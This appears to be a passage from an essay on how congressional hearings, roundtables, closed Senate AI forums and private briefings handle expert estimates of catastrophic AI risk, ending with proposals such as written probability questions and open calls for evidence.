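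The roundtable also made it easier for witnesses to respond to each other. At the Senate's AI hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus wasn't sure he was allowed to point out that Sam Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Kilmer told the roundtable's witnesses in advance that they would have time for "points of interest in each other's testimony". Even before that time, Molly Reynolds of the Brookings Institution used her opening statement to build on two principles that Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute had just set out. One was that knowing how a problem arose doesn't tell you how to fix it. Witnesses can do this at an ordinary hearing too, but it is harder when they are reading a text they filed the day before.

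Levin and Reynolds agreed on those principles, so their exchange is little evidence of how a roundtable would handle two experts who put the same risk at 2% and 30%. The subject was the culture of Congress, and every member present was something of an expert on it. Only seven of the committee's twelve members attended, and a conversation among seven people is much easier to manage than one among forty.

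In its *Final Report* (2022), the committee credited its own methods with encouraging "productive working relationships" and counted 202 recommendations over four years, 65% of which the House or others had already carried out. But the committee was unusual. It had six Democrats and six Republicans, and a recommendation needed a two-thirds vote, so at least two members of each party had to support it. It also couldn't send legislation to the House floor. Many of its recommendations carried little electoral risk, such as those on training for supervisors and information packets for new staff. Under these conditions, the members might have worked together just as well if they had sat in rows.

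Levin told the committee that members behave as they do because of the incentives they face, which is a reason to doubt that seating arrangements matter very much. Some of the strongest incentives are electoral, which Congress can't easily change, but others come from legislative work itself, including the schedule and the structure of the institution. In his view, changing that work would matter more than getting members to spend time together. The study of grandstanding provides some evidence that format does matter. It found that speeches won votes mainly at hearings where many members spoke, so a quiet roundtable may offer less to a member who wants an audience.

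The Committee on House Administration's *Modernization in the 118th Congress* describes a successor subcommittee that kept the roundtable and the mixed seating. This shows that members liked the arrangement, but the subcommittee, like the committee before it, was split evenly between the parties, so neither could outvote the other.

An ordinary subcommittee has since held a roundtable on AI, and the questions were not noticeably better. On April 16, 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met executives, academics and policy experts to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by the office of Representative Dave Min, who took part, each member raised a different concern. One asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about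 military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to take lethal action. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. His answer is consistent with a 1% chance of disaster or a 30% chance, though his support for safety research suggests that he didn't mean zero. A roundtable gives members time to ask how likely he thinks disaster is, but someone still has to think of the question.

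### The Senate's closed forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). That fall he, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, moderated the meetings and invited all their colleagues. They wrote in their policy roadmap that more than 150 experts took part and that the aim was an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom meet.

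More than 60 senators attended the first forum, on September 13, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). No committee chair could expect that many at a hearing, and the printed record of the Armed Services subcommittee hearing at which Jim Mitre testified shows two senators present. The forum was far better for getting as many senators as possible to hear a warning.

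But the senators heard from an unusual group. Of the 31 participants listed in the roadmap, 15 worked for technology companies, among them Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Only one, Deborah Raji of Berkeley, was listed with a university affiliation. Each speaker chose the topic and had three minutes, less than at most hearings. A participant, who was anonymous because of the forum's rules, told Fortune (2023) that Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, used their time to raise threats to humanity's existence. The public therefore learned that two famous men had made a risk claim, but not how likely they thought the danger was or whether anyone had objected.

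Josh Hawley refused to attend. He objected to treating advice from "the biggest monopolists in the world" as a breakthrough, Fortune (2023) reported, and told Raw Story he would have preferred the executives to testify under oath, or at least in public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also objected to the secrecy, but her more serious complaint was that senators asked no questions. Closing a meeting is supposed to allow a frank exchange. If the senators couldn't question the speakers, the first forum gave up the public record for only part of that benefit.

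In remarks published by Senate Democrats, Schumer said he asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. He presented this as a consensus, but the question was so broad that someone who wanted a single reporting rule and someone who wanted to halt development could both say yes. Young later said he had expected more disagreement over the government's role and was "frankly a little surprised," Fortune (2023) reported in December. Broad questions may partly explain why he found so little. In the same article, a participant praised the forums for allowing a focused discussion without members playing to the cameras, which is a real advantage but hard for outsiders to check.

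### Seventeen experts on doomsday

The eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, is the most useful one for judging what happens to risk claims because it was about long-term risks and what Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, called "preventing doomsday scenarios". The plan was to spend an hour on the risks and an hour on solutions. Seventeen experts took part, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI. The panel also included people with other concerns, such as Amanda Ballantyne of the labor federation AFL-CIO, and investors such as Andrew Ng and Martin Casado.

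A forum with that many people can represent a range of opinion far better than a panel of four, but in less depth. Two hours divided among 17 people is about seven minutes each, even if the senators say nothing, so an expert would have time for a claim and one answer. The roadmap partly makes up for this by linking to written statements from 16 of the 17 (it has none for the first forum), but nobody outside the room can compare those statements with what the experts said when a colleague disagreed.

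Schumer asked the participants for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), the answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Senators seldom ask for a number, so this was an improvement on most hearings. But "doom" has no agreed meaning, and the question didn't include a date. Two experts who agreed about every risk might therefore have given different answers, one saying 5% for extinction by 2040 and the other 30% for any permanent loss of human control.

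The organizers' public summaries were much blander than those answers. In Schumer (2023), *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, the first point on which "we can all agree" was that AI promised great benefits but, if left unchecked, posed immediate and long-term risks. In the roadmap's recommendations, the organizers mention a "significant level of uncertainty" about artificial general intelligence but give no range. They then ask committees to work out how likely it is and how large the risks would be, although senators had already put nearly the same question to 17 experts in one room.

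Young described the risk afterwards better than most public restatements do. He told reporters that it would be easy to describe it "in a binary fashion", as either doomsday level or not, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Schumer said that the panelists had been calmer than the public warnings. These remarks suggest that the senators left thinking of the risk as a matter of degree. But Young was one of the organizers and had spent months on the subject, so the format can't be the only reason.

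### The Sanders briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had already proposed a pause in AI development when he invited his colleagues to a private, hour-long briefing on September 16, 2026. In his letter, he asked for "SERIOUS discussions" and described AI's dangers to humanity as extraordinary (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

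| Event | Speakers | Staff of leading AI developers | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate forum on AI risk, December 2023 | 17 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Written statements and the organizers' summaries |
| Sanders briefing, September 16, 2026 | 3 | None scheduled | What speakers told reporters |
| Hawley hearing, September 30, 2026 | 5 | None (Altman declined) | A recording and written testimony |

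Of these three events, only the forum brought the companies and their critics together, and it was held behind closed doors. Three events are too few to establish a rule, but companies seem more willing to talk in private. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the House Homeland Security Committee on their advanced models and what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had given several such briefings to committees that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

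If a company tells a committee in a private meeting that its models pose little danger to water systems, the engineer with the 10% estimate can't object, because she won't know anyone said it. If the company said it at a public hearing, she could at least write to the committee the next day. A company can also be the one left out. Cotra could tell senators what she had learned about OpenAI's agents, but no one from OpenAI was scheduled to speak, so the senators had little chance of hearing its reply.

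The most dramatic claim also reached the news, even though the briefing was private. As he left, Hinton warned that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits on AI, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article in the Greek edition of HuffPost. The warning included a deadline, which most witnesses don't give. But the public didn't hear any questions the senators had asked about it, such as what would become impossible after a year. A closed briefing followed by public remarks can therefore leave the public with less context for a claim than a hearing would.

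After the talk, Tegmark told Fox that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He may be right, but a speaker is not the best judge of his own effect, and senators who spend an hour at a talk on extraordinary dangers are probably worried already.

An organizer with a strong view can choose like-minded speakers for a public or a private event, so it would be unfair to blame the one-sided program on the event being closed. In April 2026, Sanders had held a public discussion with Chinese and American scientists. All four panelists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's, which put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. But because that panel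 was public, anyone who watched it could publish a rebuttal.

Private briefings are easiest to justify when the details are dangerous, as with the briefing on biological weapons that Dario Amodei offered senators in 2023. They are harder to justify for forecasts. An expert who privately tells senators that a disaster is 30% likely takes almost no risk with her reputation, since nobody can check the figure later. This may make her more candid, but it also lets her exaggerate more safely.

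### Asking everyone first

A select committee in the British House of Commons usually starts an inquiry by publishing its questions and inviting written evidence from anyone. The committee publishes most of what it accepts and chooses some people to question in person. In Congress, an outsider can also send comments, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy did before Ted Budd's hearing in March 2026, but by then the chair has normally picked the witnesses. Because written evidence comes first in the British process, an unknown engineer has a chance to earn an invitation with a good submission.

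The Commons science committee used this procedure in an inquiry into AI governance that opened in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. Its interim report, in August 2023, listed twelve challenges, including bias, privacy, copyright and jobs, and ending with the possibility that AI threatens human life. A chair who builds a hearing around one theme, as Hawley and Budd did, could not have covered most of them.

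An open call can get a claim onto a committee's list without helping anyone judge the size of the risk. In this case, the committee wrote that some people consider AI a major threat to human life and that, if this is possible, governments need to protect national security. That is a fair way to report a disputed idea, but the committee used the same kind of sentence for bias, which already had many documented cases, as for a threat that some experts rate at 20% and others at nearly zero.

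Open calls for evidence are also biased, because people choose whether to respond. Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists in water systems and 50 of them are alarmed about AI. If 40% of the alarmed specialists respond but only 4% of the others do, the committee receives 20 submissions from alarmed specialists and 38 from the rest. Alarmed specialists would then account for 34% of the submissions despite being only 5% of the profession. Companies that employ staff to answer such calls can tilt the total the other way.

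Helene Helboe Pedersen, Darren Halpin and Anne Rasmussen compared the evidence that committees received in Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands, which have different rules for inviting or admitting evidence. They found that these rules influenced which kinds of groups took part and how far a few of them dominated. This supports the idea that the rules of access shape what a committee hears, but it doesn't show which rules produce more accurate claims about risk. The three countries also differ in many other ways, including the strength of their interest groups.

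Open calls also produce a lot of reading. If an inquiry attracts 100 submissions of 5,000 words each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 33 hours to read them all. Members won't do that, so staff decide which submissions matter. An open call therefore moves some of the chair's power over access to staff. But it also leaves a public record, so if the committee ignored a careful warning, anyone can find it later and ask why.

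### Changes a committee could try

None of these formats reliably gets an expert to say how likely a harm is, which suggests asking directly and in writing. Before a hearing, a committee could send every witness the same two or three questions, each with a defined event and a date, and print the answers side by side. Schumer's question about p(doom) and the New York City Council's request to "quantify the risk" were rough attempts at this, but both drew refusals and neither defined the event well. No committee seems to have tried the more careful version.

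The best objection is that printing guesses in a table could make them look like measurements. Hinton said in September 2026 that the risk of losing control of AI was significant but that experts were guessing at the odds, according to *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026). A committee can reduce this danger by asking for a range and the reasons for it, and by accepting "I don't know". If five witnesses give ranges that hardly overlap, members will see that the witnesses are guessing, which they can't see when each one just says "could".

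A neutral summary of expert opinion, published a few days before the hearing, would help members notice when a witness is far from the mainstream. This idea has been only partly tested. Koehler's experiments suggest that a summary won't fully remove false balance. The polygraph study of 1983 shows that a technical office can produce something similar in time for a hearing and that some members will use it. Nobody appears to have tested whether legislators who receive a summary understand testimony better than those who don't. Whoever wrote the summary would also have to decide whom to count as an expert on AI risk, and that choice would be contentious.

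Giving witnesses time to respond to each other takes much less time. Two minutes each for five witnesses would take ten minutes, the length of two members' turns. The modernization committee allowed five minutes each, but nobody compared its hearings with similar ones that lacked the extra time. Like any confrontation between witnesses, it would probably help most when a witness has simply left something out, and it might make false balance worse if one witness holds a view that very few colleagues share.

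American committees could borrow the open call without adopting the whole British system. A chair could ask for short written submissions on a new subject and reserve one seat on the panel for someone found through them. Open calls are routine in Britain, but the reserved seat is apparently untried. Chairs might accept it because they would give up only one seat and could find a witness the other party hadn't already thought of.

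Organizers of private briefings could publish a list of the speakers, their written statements and the range of their estimates, without saying who gave which estimate. The Insight Forums published most of the first two. Unnamed estimates would protect an employee who thinks a risk is higher than her company admits, but they would work better in a group of 17 than in a group of three, where others could easily guess who said what. Publishing unnamed estimates also seems to be untested in Congress.

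Committees could find out which of these changes work, because they hold enough hearings to compare. A committee could draw lots to decide which hearings include written probability questions or time for replies. The day after each hearing, it could ask the aides who attended to state the probability, period and conditions that a witness had attached to her main claim. The share of correct answers would measure how accurately the aides had understood and remembered the claims, which a transcript cannot show. Few chairs would let chance decide the format of a hearing on their own bill. Kilmer suggested subcommittees as a good place to experiment, and their exploratory hearings would be the easiest to start with because no vote depends on them.
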